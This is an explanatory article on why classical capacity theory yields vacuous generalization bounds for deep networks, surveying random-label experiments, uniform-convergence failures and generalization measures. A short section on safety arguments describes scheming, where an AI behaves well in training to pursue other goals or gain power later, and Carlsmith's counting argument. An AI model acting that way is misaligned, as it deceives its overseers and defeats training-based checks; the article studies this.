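# Why Classical Capacity Theory Fails for Deep Networks, and What Safety Arguments Lose

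## What capacity theory says and how it enters safety arguments

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a model fitted to a sample of data will also do well on data outside the sample. Its classical answer, which goes back to work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971, depends more on the set of models a learning procedure chooses from than on the model it chooses. The flexibility of this set is called its capacity. If the set is too inflexible to fit arbitrary data, a model from it that does fit the data has probably captured a real pattern.

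Deep neural networks, the kind of model behind current AI systems, do well on new data even though they come from sets of models with enormous capacity. The classical theorems still hold for these networks, but the bounds they give are useless. This matters for AI safety because several common arguments about what a trained system will do, some alarming and some reassuring, rely on capacity reasoning.

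### Training error, true error and the gap

In supervised learning, a procedure receives inputs with their correct labels and returns a rule for labelling new inputs. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour and softness, each scored from 0 to 1. Every mango is a point in a square, and a model marks part of the square "good". The mangoes the buyer has tasted are the training data.

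Every procedure considers only some of the conceivable ways of marking the square. The hypothesis class, written $H$, is the set of all models the procedure could return. For example, it might be all the ways of cutting the square in two with a straight line. For a neural network with a fixed architecture, $H$ contains the function the network computes at each setting of its weights (or parameters), the numbers that training adjusts.

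The training error $L_S(h)$ of a model $h$ is the fraction of the sample $S$ that it gets wrong, and its true error $L_D(h)$ is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong. The generalization gap is the true error minus the training error. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, point out that true error therefore equals training error plus the gap. Large networks can often bring their training error to zero, and their true error then equals the gap.

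The theory's one large assumption is that training examples and fresh examples are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one fixed distribution $D$, which the learner does not know. All the standard guarantees depend on this. For the mango buyer, it means that next month's fruit must come from the same mix of growers and seasons as last month's, and that the stallholder must not work out what the buyer looks for and rearrange the display.

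### The finite-class bound

Take a single model and fix it before seeing any data. Whether it errs on an example is then the toss of a biased coin, with bias $L_D(h)$, and its training error on $n$ examples is the average of $n$ independent tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, gives

$$P\big(|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

However, training picks a model because it did well on this sample, so the model is not fixed in advance. Sutherland (2025) explains in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* that because the choice of model depended on all of the training examples, the model's errors on them are no longer independent of one another, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, more likely than not at least one of them will get ten heads, but that record doesn't help predict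 the person's next toss.

The remedy is to ask for more. If the gap is small for every model in the class at once, it is small for whichever one the procedure picks, however it picks. This property is uniform convergence. For a finite class it follows from the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Adding up Hoeffding's bound over all $|H|$ models gives

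$$P\big(\text{some } h \in H \text{ has a gap larger than } \varepsilon\big)\le 2|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Now set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the chance of an unlucky sample that one is willing to tolerate, and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in $H$ satisfies

$$|L_D(h)-L_S(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as the class gets larger. With 50,000 examples and $\delta$ at 5%, the gap is at most about 1.0 percentage points for a class of 500 models and 1.3 for a class of a million.

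Even when the gap is small, the error can be large, because the best model in a small class may still be bad. The bound also doesn't help in choosing which small class to use. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a toy example with the numbers 0 to 18 and arithmetic modulo 19. A learner sees that an unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is $f(x)=x$, but $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ fits just as well, and it sends 0 to 9.

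The obvious guess and the other one each belong to a class of 361 functions, and both classes have the same guarantee. The first class contains the functions of the form $ax+b$. The second contains the functions that share the other guess's two leading terms but can have any values for the remaining two coefficients. The second class does look tailored to the data, and the theorem applies only if the learner chooses the class before seeing the data, but a learner could have chosen that class in advance. Of all the functions on these nineteen numbers, $19^{16}$ agree with the three observations, and they split evenly over the nineteen possible answers at 0. This is a simple case of a no-free-lunch theorem.

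Something other than the data must therefore lead a learner to prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. This is called inductive bias. It can be a restriction, which excludes some models from the class, or a preference among the models that remain. Capacity theory prescribes a strong restriction but leaves the learner to find a suitable one.

### Shattering and VC dimension

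There are infinitely many straight lines in a square, so $\ln|H|$ is infinite and the bound above is no help. But most of those lines are indistinguishable on any given sample, because shifting a line without crossing a mango changes no label. We can therefore count the different labelings the class can produce on $n$ points, which number at most $2^n$ when there are two possible labels.

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definitions. A class of functions shatters a set of $n$ points if it can produce all $2^n$ labelings of them. Its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

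Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. A line can separate any one corner of a triangle from the other two, or leave all three on the same side. Since either side can be labeled "good", lines can produce all eight labelings of the corners. No set of four points allows every labeling. If one point lies within the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from the three corners. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. In $k$ dimensions, linear separators have VC dimension $k+1$, which is also their number of parameters.

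Once $n$ exceeds the VC dimension $d$, the number of labelings stops doubling with each new point and grows only like a polynomial in $n$ of degree $d$. A more careful union bound can then run over labelings instead of models, which replaces $\ln|H|$ with roughly $d\ln n$. By the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, a class of models for a problem with two labels has uniform convergence, whatever the distribution, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The number of examples needed to keep the gap below $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^2$.

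The "only if" half has a short and instructive argument. Suppose a class shatters some set of $2n$ points and the learner sees labels for $n$ of them. Every possible labelling of the other half is still open, because for each there is a model in the class that matches it and the training data too. Whatever the learner guesses, some distribution makes it wrong. (Some distribution, not the one the learner actually faces. A good deal hangs on this later.)

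A family of classifiers with only one parameter can have infinite VC dimension, so capacity is not the same as the number of parameters, although the straight-line example may suggest that it is. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite an example from Vapnik, the sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, where a point counts as positive if the curve is above zero there. These curves can produce any labels on the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, for as many points as desired. The required $\alpha$ is $\pi$ times the sum of 1 and $10^i$ for each point $10^{-i}$ that should be negative. The digits of $\alpha/\pi$ record the labels, so one real number can store a list of any length. For the labels plus, minus, plus, this gives $\alpha=101\pi$, and the sines of $10.1\pi$, $1.01\pi$ and $0.101\pi$ are positive, negative and positive.

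A class with many parameters can also have low capacity. Hardt and Recht describe linear separators that must keep a distance of at least $\gamma$ from the data, where no data point has length greater than $D$. The VC dimension of this class is about $D^2/\gamma^2$ regardless of the number of dimensions, so its capacity can be low even with a billion parameters. Capacity is a property of the class and does not depend on whether its individual functions are simple. A short list of very complicated functions, fixed in advance, has low capacity because it is short.

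Neural networks can have large VC dimensions. Most results concern ReLU networks, whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For $W$ weights in $L$ layers, Bartlett and colleagues proved that the VC dimension is at most of order $WL\log W$, and they constructed networks that reach order $WL\log(W/L)$. For realistic depths, these bounds agree up to a constant factor, so among networks with the same number of weights, the largest attainable VC dimension grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Their construction stores the labels in the binary digits of certain weights and uses the later layers to extract the digits a few at a time, which is similar to the sine trick.

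### Trading fit against capacity

A learner who must name one class in advance risks choosing one so small that even its best member is poor (underfitting), or one so large that the procedure finds a member that matches the accidents of the sample (overfitting). Vapnik's structural risk minimization addresses this by using a sequence of classes of growing capacity, such as rules based on polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. It divides the tolerated failure probability $\delta$ among the classes so that all their bounds hold simultaneously, then chooses the model with the smallest sum of training error and the bound for the first class that contains it. A cubic is therefore chosen over a straight line only if it reduces training error by more than it increases the bound. This is an inductive bias of the preference kind, and it is the theoretical model for regularization, the practice of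 penalizing complicated solutions during training.

The same trade-off gives the textbook U-shaped bias-variance curve, which plots error against capacity. As capacity grows, training error keeps falling, while true error falls to a minimum and then rises because of overfitting. Here "bias" means the error that remains because the class lacks a good model, and "variance" means the error that comes from sensitivity to the particular sample.

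The curve has weaker support than its fame suggests. The theory proves only that the *guarantee* on error gets worse as capacity rises. Statisticians had good evidence from experience that the error itself also gets worse, but no general theorem that it must. Engineers did not plug numbers into the bounds when they built things. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the bounds are too loose for that and served to justify standard practice in a general way.

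### A million parameters and 50,000 images

It is worth putting in the numbers once. Strictly speaking the finite-class bound is enough, since every class that runs on a computer is finite: Sutherland notes that bounded memory allows only so many models. Take a network with a million weights of 32 bits each. There are $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\ln|H|$ is about 22.2 million. For training data take 50,000 images, the size of the training set in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. With $\delta$ at 5%, the term $\ln(2/\delta)$ adds 3.7, which is nothing. The bound is

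$$\sqrt{\frac{22{,}180{,}000}{100{,}000}}\approx 15.$$

With 95% confidence, the true error of the trained network exceeds its training error by no more than 15, which is uninformative because error rates cannot exceed 1.

More data would lower the bound, but it would take about 11 million images to bring it down to 1, where it still excludes nothing, and 1.1 billion to bring it to 0.1. Sutherland does a similar calculation for a 100-megabyte network and finds that it would need about 28 billion examples to guarantee even a 50% chance of coming within 20 percentage points of the best model in the class. Hardt and Recht observe that for model families whose VC dimension grows with the parameter count, the VC bound also becomes useless once there are more parameters than examples.

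Deep networks nevertheless work in practice. Hardt and Recht report results for a network with about 1.6 million parameters on these same 50,000 images. Without explicit regularization, it labelled every training image correctly and got just under 86% of the test images right. The measured gap between training and test error was 0.14, while the finite-class bound for a network of that size, at 32 bits per weight, is about 19.

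A bound of this sort is vacuous, meaning that it is true but no better than the trivial bound. The network's gap was below the theorem's bound of 19, but a gap of 0.9 would have been too. The network's success is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem gave no reason to expect it. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the general point that deep learning could not contradict the classical theory, because the theory is a body of mathematical results. A learner needs low capacity to have a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution. A learner without that guarantee may still do very well on the distribution it happens to face, but the theory can't be used to predict whether it will.

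Some of the looseness comes from the union bound, which treats two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one weight as two separate chances of failure, even though their errors are almost identical. Guarantees based on the length of the code needed to describe a trained network, or on data held back from training, can be much tighter. In one experiment, ordinary networks fitted completely random labels, which is evidence against the idea that training reaches only a small, low-capacity part of the class.

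### Where safety arguments pick this up

Capacity theory addresses only whether a model does well on average on data like its training data. Safety arguments usually depend on whether the model does well on rare or unfamiliar inputs, or whether it learned what its developers intended.

True error is an average over inputs, so it can hide rare but dangerous failures. If one input in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind and the model fails on all of them, its true error rises by only 0.0001, which is far too small to show up in the bounds. Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a model and those it meets in use, is a worse problem because it removes the i.i.d. assumption. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a cow detector whose training and test images all show cows in grassy fields. The detector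 may come to rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. Its training error and its true error on grassy fields would both be low, with a negligible gap between them, so the theory's guarantee would hold even though the detector could not reliably recognize cows elsewhere.

Safety researchers' biggest worry about an AI system's intentions is scheming, in which the system behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word more narrowly, for systems that play along with training specifically to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. A scheming system would have no unusual generalization gap, because it behaves well on everything that resembles its training data.

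Capacity theory treats training as a choice from a set of possible models, and safety arguments take over that picture in three forms.

The first is a counting argument that most models fitting the training data are bad, so training will probably produce a bad one. Carlsmith gives the basic case for expecting schemers in this form, arguing that a very wide variety of goals would motivate scheming, while the non-scheming goals compatible with good training performance are much more specific.

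A more hopeful argument is that a small enough model has room only for what its task demands, leaving none for unwanted algorithms. The closest argument in Carlsmith concerns the extra reasoning a schemer must do, rather than model size. Reasoning about its long-term goal and its chances of escape may hurt the schemer's performance in training.

Another inference in safety arguments is that a system that performed well on a large body of examples will keep performing well when people rely on it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are explicit that a classical guarantee only relates results on sampled examples to expected results under the same measure of error and the same distribution, and that it does not by itself establish that the system does what its developers wanted.

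## Networks that fit random labels, and the limits of uniform convergence

A 2016 experiment made it much harder to believe that a theorem about only the weight settings training can reach would explain why the network works. Such a theorem had seemed possible because the finite-class calculation counts every setting, while training may reach only a few. This overcounting might have been the only reason the calculation gave a bound of 19 on a gap of 0.14.

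### Training on labels that mean nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used a randomization test from statistics. They trained standard image classifiers on the true labels, then again on a copy of the data in which they had replaced every label with a random one, leaving no relationship between images and labels to learn. They kept the architecture, learning rates and training algorithm the same.

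Every experiment used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. The CIFAR-10 experiments used cut-down versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks (they scan an image with small filters). They also used two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. The team switched two regularizers on and off: weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and random cropping, which shows the network a slightly different cut of each image each time. The table gives test accuracy on the true labels in percent. Its last column gives training and test accuracy for random labels without regularizers. Training accuracy on the true labels was at least 99.8% in every case.

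| Network (number of weights) | Cropping and weight decay | Cropping only | Weight decay only | Neither | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (1,649,402) | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 | 100 / 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalization (1,649,402) | – | – | 83.00 | 82.00 | 100 / 10.12 |
| AlexNet (1,387,786) | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers (1,735,178) | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100 / 10.48 |
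| MLP, one hidden layer (1,209,866) | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |

(Batch normalization, which the second row leaves out, rescales the signals inside a network during training.)

With random labels, the networks matched almost every training label but scored about 10% on the test images, which is chance for ten categories. Changing only the labels therefore moves Inception's gap between training and test accuracy from 0.14 to 0.90. Its VC dimension is the same in both cases, as is any other quantity that depends only on the architecture.

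The result held at larger scale on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories. The full-sized Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the random labels assigned to these photographs, although nobody had tuned it for this. With weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training), it still fitted 91.18%.

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted the images, first by applying one fixed shuffle of the pixels to every image, then by shuffling each image differently, and finally by replacing the pixels with Gaussian noise. The networks fitted all three versions. They even began to fit the scrambled and pure-noise images sooner than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images are further apart from each other than photographs of the same kind of animal are.

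Other data sets were only partly corrupted, with each label having probability $p$ of being replaced by a random one. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every $p$, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as $p$ approached 1. At intermediate values, the networks must have learned the remaining pattern while memorizing the exceptions. Memorizing lengthened training by only a small constant factor.

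"Memorizing" is a slightly misleading word here, since some of what a network learns from random labels is useful in later training. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. In some setups, the second round of training was faster than training from scratch, even when the new images had real labels, because the first-layer weights had aligned with the main directions of variation in the images. In other setups, it was slower.

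### What the regularizers contributed

On CIFAR-10, the regularizers raise test accuracy by a few percentage points, while replacing the three-layer MLP with Inception raises it by 33. The regularizers have a larger effect on ImageNet, where test accuracy was 77.84% with augmentation (random changes to the images), dropout and weight decay, 72.95% with augmentation alone, 67.18% with weight decay alone and 59.80% with none of them. Losing 18 points is serious in practice, but 59.80% is still about 600 times chance accuracy, so the regularizers cannot be the main reason that the network generalizes.

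These regularizers also don't reliably prevent memorization. With weight decay, Inception and the larger MLP still fitted all the random CIFAR-10 labels, and the smaller MLP fitted 99.21%. Inception fitted 99.93% with random cropping and 99.28% with flips and rotations, after longer training. Only AlexNet failed to converge on random labels with weight decay. But weight decay raised AlexNet's test accuracy on real labels only from 76.07% to 77.36%, so blocking memorization can't explain why AlexNet generalizes either.

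### A small network that can fit anything

The experiments establish that training finds weights that fit noise. Zhang and colleagues also proved that very few weights are needed for such weights to exist. For any $n$ distinct points with $d$ coordinates each, a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can produce any $n$ outputs. The network computes

$$c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\max(a\cdot x-b_j,\,0),$$

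where $a$ holds $d$ numbers and $b$ and $w$ hold $n$ each.

To construct the network, we choose a direction $a$ along which all the points have different positions, and number them in order. We place each threshold $b_j$ just before the $j$-th point, so unit $j$ outputs zero on all earlier points. Only the first unit is active on the first point, so we can set $w_1$ to give the first label. The first two units are active on the second point, so we set $w_2$ to give the second label after accounting for the first unit's contribution. We set the remaining weights in the same way, and each leaves the earlier outputs unchanged.

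For points at positions 1, 2 and 3, thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and desired outputs 1, 0 and 1, this construction gives weights of 2, −6 and 10. Fitting the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which the team cropped to 2,352 numbers each, would take 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of what Inception has. The constructed network is extremely wide, and nobody would build it. The theorem does not cover Inception, so the evidence for Inception comes from the experiment.

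### Why "effective capacity" does not rescue the classical account

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random-label result refutes one defense of the classical account. This defense distinguishes the nominal class, which contains everything the architecture can express, from the effective class, which contains only what training reaches. If the effective class is small, uniform convergence holds for it, and good performance on real photographs is expected.

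The effective class does not have low capacity, because the measured training error was zero on photographs with randomly drawn labels. Low capacity would guarantee a small gap between training error and true error on every distribution, including this one. No model can get its true error below 90% on these random labels, so the training error would have to be close to 90% too.

There are $10^{50{,}000}$ ways to put ten labels on 50,000 images. The networks fitted a labelling drawn at random, so unless the draw was extremely lucky, training can fit a large share of these labellings. The effective class must then contain something like $10^{50{,}000}$ functions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 115,000, so the finite-class bound is $\sqrt{115{,}000/100{,}000}\approx 1.07$. Counting only the functions that training reaches could thus lower the bound from 19 to about 1.07, which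 is still vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Finer measures of capacity do no better. Rademacher complexity is the average, over random labels $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1, of the best match that any member of the class achieves:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\Big].$$

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, which is nearly what the experiment tested. For a class that fits them, the value is close to its maximum of 1, and the resulting bound is trivial. Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model can change when one training example changes. Uniform stability depends on the algorithm but not on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the network trained on true labels, which generalizes, from the one trained on random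 labels, which doesn't.

### The noise floor

Real data sets contain some wrong or ambiguous labels, and these set a limit of their own. Let $q$ be the lowest true error that any model could achieve. A network $\hat h$ that fits its training data perfectly has $L_S(\hat h)=0$, so

$$L_D(\hat h)-L_S(\hat h)=L_D(\hat h)\ge q.$$

Replacing a fifth of the labels in a ten-category problem with random ones makes 18% of all labels wrong. Even a network that recovered the true pattern everywhere else would have a gap of at least 18 percentage points, so no correct bound on the gap can be smaller. This minimum stays the same as the data grow, whereas the classical bounds shrink to zero.

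Sterkenburg and colleagues' conclusion that bounds in this situation must be vacuous is too strong if "vacuous" means no better than trivial, because a guarantee that the gap is at most 18% would be well worth having. But such a guarantee has to be almost exact. Theorists usually tolerate a proof that overstates the gap by a factor of six, since enough data will make up for it. Here a factor of six turns 18% into 108%, and more data does not reduce it.

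### Bounds that grow with the training set

One retreat remained open. Training may reach an enormous number of functions across all conceivable label sets, but only a small and well-behaved collection when the labels are real. This is a claim about one algorithm on one distribution, and fitting random labels does not refute it. Much of the theory that followed tried to make it precise by measuring the weights that SGD finds. Two influential bounds have roughly the form

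$$\frac{(\text{product of the layers' spectral norms})\times(\text{distance from initialization})}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The distance is how far training moved the weights from their random starting values, suitably scaled. The margin $\gamma$ is how far the correct category's score exceeds the highest score among the other categories.

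Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether these bounds shrink as the training set size $n$ grows, a more basic requirement than being small. They trained networks of depth five and width 1,024 on handwritten digits from MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$. The distance from initialization grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the bounds grew as $n^{0.68}$ despite having $\sqrt n$ in the denominator. At these rates, sixteen times as much data would reduce the test error by a factor of 3.3 and increase the bounds by a factor of 6.6.

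Whether the bounds grow with the number of training examples, $n$, depends on the training settings. In Nagarajan (2021), *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, the bounds fell with $n$ when the batch size was 32, but only as $n^{-0.23}$, while test error fell as $n^{-0.44}$. With $n$ fixed at 16,384, smaller batches lowered the test error but raised the bounds by a couple of orders of magnitude. A bound that moves in the opposite direction from test error is worse than one that is merely loose, because it can't be used to compare two networks.

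### The mirrored training set

These failures might still be due to the particular norms. To rule that out, Nagarajan and Kolter asked how tight a uniform convergence bound could be if it were tailored to one algorithm and one distribution. They discard a fraction $\delta$ of possible training sets as unlucky and keep only the class of models that the algorithm returns on the remaining sets. The tightest uniform bound is then the largest difference, across all of these models and all of the remaining sets, between a model's true error and its error on a training set. Shrinking the class further would leave out models that the algorithm returns.

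The simplest case in which even this bound fails comes from Nagarajan's thesis. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the origin. The learner returns a model that labels every input correctly except the opposite $-x$ of each training point $x$. Its training error is zero, and so is its true error, because a fresh input has zero probability of being exactly one of these opposite points. Yet the model trained on the set $S$ mislabels every example in $S'$, the set formed by replacing each point of $S$ with its opposite.

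The proof that the bound fails needs only that the cloud is symmetric:

1. Choose any collection of training sets to keep, with total probability at least $1-\delta$.
2. Draw a training set $S$. The probability that it falls outside the collection is at most $\delta$.
3. Its mirror image $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$, so the probability that $S'$ falls outside is also at most $\delta$.
4. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, both are therefore inside. If $\delta$ is below one half, at least one such pair exists.
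5. The model trained on $S$ is in the class, and $S'$ is among the sets on which the bound must hold. The model's true error is 0 and its error on $S'$ is 1, so the bound is at least 1.

Uniform convergence allows only one discarded fraction for all models together. If there were a single model, $S'$ could go into that fraction as one bad set among countless good ones. But every model has a different bad set, so discarding $S'$ does not solve the problem for the others.

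That learner is contrived, so Nagarajan and Kolter give an example with a linear classifier and ordinary gradient descent. In a version simplified to one signal direction, each input has one signal coordinate and $N$ coordinates of Gaussian noise independent of the label. The signal coordinate is $2y/\sqrt n$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the noise vector has a squared length of about 32. The weights start at zero, and each training example adds $y$ times its input to them.

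The arithmetic is short. After $n$ examples the signal weight is $2\sqrt n$, so the signal contributes $2\sqrt n\times 2y/\sqrt n=4y$ to the score of any input. Multiply the score by the true label, so that a positive result means a correct answer:

- On a fresh input the result is 4, plus a random term with a typical size of $32\sqrt{n/N}$. With 1,024 noise coordinates per training example, that size is 1, and the classifier errs about 3 times in 100,000.
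- On a training input the result is about 36, because the input's own noise vector is part of the weights and contributes another 32.
- On a mirrored training input, with the same signal and the noise reversed, the result is about 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier gets all of these wrong.

Reversed Gaussian noise is as likely as the original, so the five steps still hold with small corrections. For $\delta$ up to a quarter and enough noise coordinates, the generalization gap is at most a small $\varepsilon$, while the tightest uniform bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$. The bound is useless even when every model in the pared-down class has a true error below $\varepsilon$.

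The third example uses a neural network and has no special noise coordinates. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.1. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on between 4,096 and 65,536 points. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$, where $n$ is the number of training points. They then moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, even when there were about 60,000 of them. The decision boundary bulges around each training point far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere, 0.1 away, but the bulges take up so little of the space that random test points almost never land in them.

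Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture, but do not prove, that deep networks in general have a boundary like this, simple on a large scale and crinkled around the training data. Their evidence is a theorem about a linear model, a calculation for an infinitely wide network with exponential units, and an experiment on artificial data drawn from spheres.

None of this contradicts the fundamental theorem. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalizes on a particular distribution.

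### Ways around the mirrored set

The classifier's error on the mirrored set is higher than its true error. The usual worry about overfitting is the opposite, that a model looks better on its training data than it is. The argument works because uniform convergence limits the gap between training error and true error in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their argument would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but that they know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. Even PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover a random choice among models and which theorists usually state in one direction, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

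They also exclude explicit regularization, so uniform convergence may still work for methods such as gradient descent with weight decay. This makes the result less relevant to engineers, who mostly do regularize, but it doesn't explain why networks generalize, since Zhang and colleagues found that they do so even with the regularizers off.

In *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) apply uniform convergence to a surrogate for the trained classifier, a related predictor that may fit the training data less well but belongs to a class with a small uniform gap. In the linear example, the natural surrogate is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It has one weight left, so an ordinary bound covers it. The geometry of high-dimensional noise then implies that the noise weights rarely change an answer on fresh inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered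 this stripped-down classifier and objected that a bound for it would not fully explain the original. Their objection is partly right. The surrogate argument does bound the original's error, but uniform convergence only covers the surrogate, and the step from there to the original relies on knowledge of the distribution.

Another repair changes which pairs of models and data sets count. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, require a small gap only for models that fit the sample perfectly. The classifier trained on $S$ gets everything in $S'$ wrong, so on $S'$ it isn't an interpolator and the offending pair drops out. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs they prove that, with high probability, every interpolator $w$ whose weights have norm at most $B$ satisfies

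$$L_D(w)\le(1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2}{n}.$$

Here $L_D$ is the expected squared error, $B$ is at least the norm of the true weights, and $\gamma$ is now a correction that vanishes as $n$ grows.

The constant in front tends to exactly 1, which is necessary for the bound to approach the noise level. In favourable cases it does so when evaluated at the smallest norm that fits the noise, so the bound is tight. Because the bound covers all interpolators of low norm, it identifies low norm as the reason for the good result, which a direct analysis of one solution would not do. Koehler and colleagues see no reason why such bounds should fail for other kinds of data, but their proof depends on Gaussian inputs and a linear model. Uniform convergence can therefore explain some cases of interpolation, but nobody has yet extended the explanation to a network like Inception.

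### Ranking the measures by experiment

Even a vacuous bound could be useful if the quantity inside it were larger for networks that generalize worse. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this for about 40 quantities. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying the batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer. They scored each quantity by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if, for every pair of networks, the one with the higher value had the larger generalization gap, and −1 if it never did.

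A high score can be misleading, because a quantity that encoded only a network's depth and was otherwise random would have scored 0.362 in this collection. The team therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the settings, which lowers that quantity's score to 0.11.

Many norm-based measures predicted the generalization gap poorly, and the product of spectral norms had a strongly *negative* correlation with it. This fits what Nagarajan saw with small batches, where the norms rose and test error fell. Measures of sharpness, meaning how much the training error rises when the weights move slightly, performed best. Some measures of the training process, such as its speed and gradient noise, were also predictive.

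*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 of these measures with 1.6 million ranking evaluations and found that averages also make them look better than they are. A theory of generalization ought to hold under all the conditions it claims to cover, so the analysis looked at the worst experimental conditions for each measure instead of the average. Every measure had at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the direction of change wrongly. Most did get the effect of a larger training set right, which is in tension with the bounds that grew with training set size on MNIST, although those bounds also shrank with larger batches.

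### Why no measure can work everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that, for overparameterized models, no generalization bound computed only from the training set and the trained model can be uniformly tight. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true error for every combination of algorithm and distribution.

It is easy to construct a single case in which a valid error bound $C$ is loose. Suppose a learner returns, of all the models that fit the data perfectly, the one with the smallest value of $C$. The true labelling also fits the data perfectly, so its value of $C$ is at least as large. If the class is too rich for the amount of data, this learner, like every other, must often have a large error. When it does, $C$ must be large for the learner's choice, and therefore also for the true labelling. A second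 learner that happens to return the true labelling then has zero error but a large bound.

The full theorem shows that such cases are common. If the class has VC dimension $d$ and there are at most $d/2$ training examples, any estimate of the true error is off by at least about 1/8 for at least 49% of the combinations. A network needn't be very big for the theorem to apply. In Zhang and colleagues' construction, a network with about 202,000 weights can label 100,000 CIFAR-10 images in every possible way, so the theorem applies to it with 50,000 training images. Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem covers VC, Rademacher, norm and sharpness bounds and some compression bounds, but they acknowledge that others would disagree about which bounds it covers.

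Their second result is that, even when the algorithm is known, no bound can be tight for all distributions if the algorithm learns certain families of functions well. One such family is the parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among a fixed set of input bits is odd. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If both fit the sample and the algorithm returns one of them, the true error of that parity is either 0 or 1/2, so any estimate is off by at least 1/4 in one of the two cases. Specific network architectures trained by SGD provably learn suitable sets of parities, so the result applies to some neural networks.

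These theorems do not rule out bounds that assume something about the distribution, or the use of validation sets. Gastpar and colleagues set validation sets aside because they measure performance after the fact and give little insight into why a model works. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use extra data in a similar way to compute numerical bounds for ordinary networks from the surrogate idea. They train a second model, the surrogate, that has a good guarantee, and count how often the two models disagree on unlabelled examples kept out of training. The original network's error can exceed the surrogate's by at most the true disagreement rate, which the count estimates.

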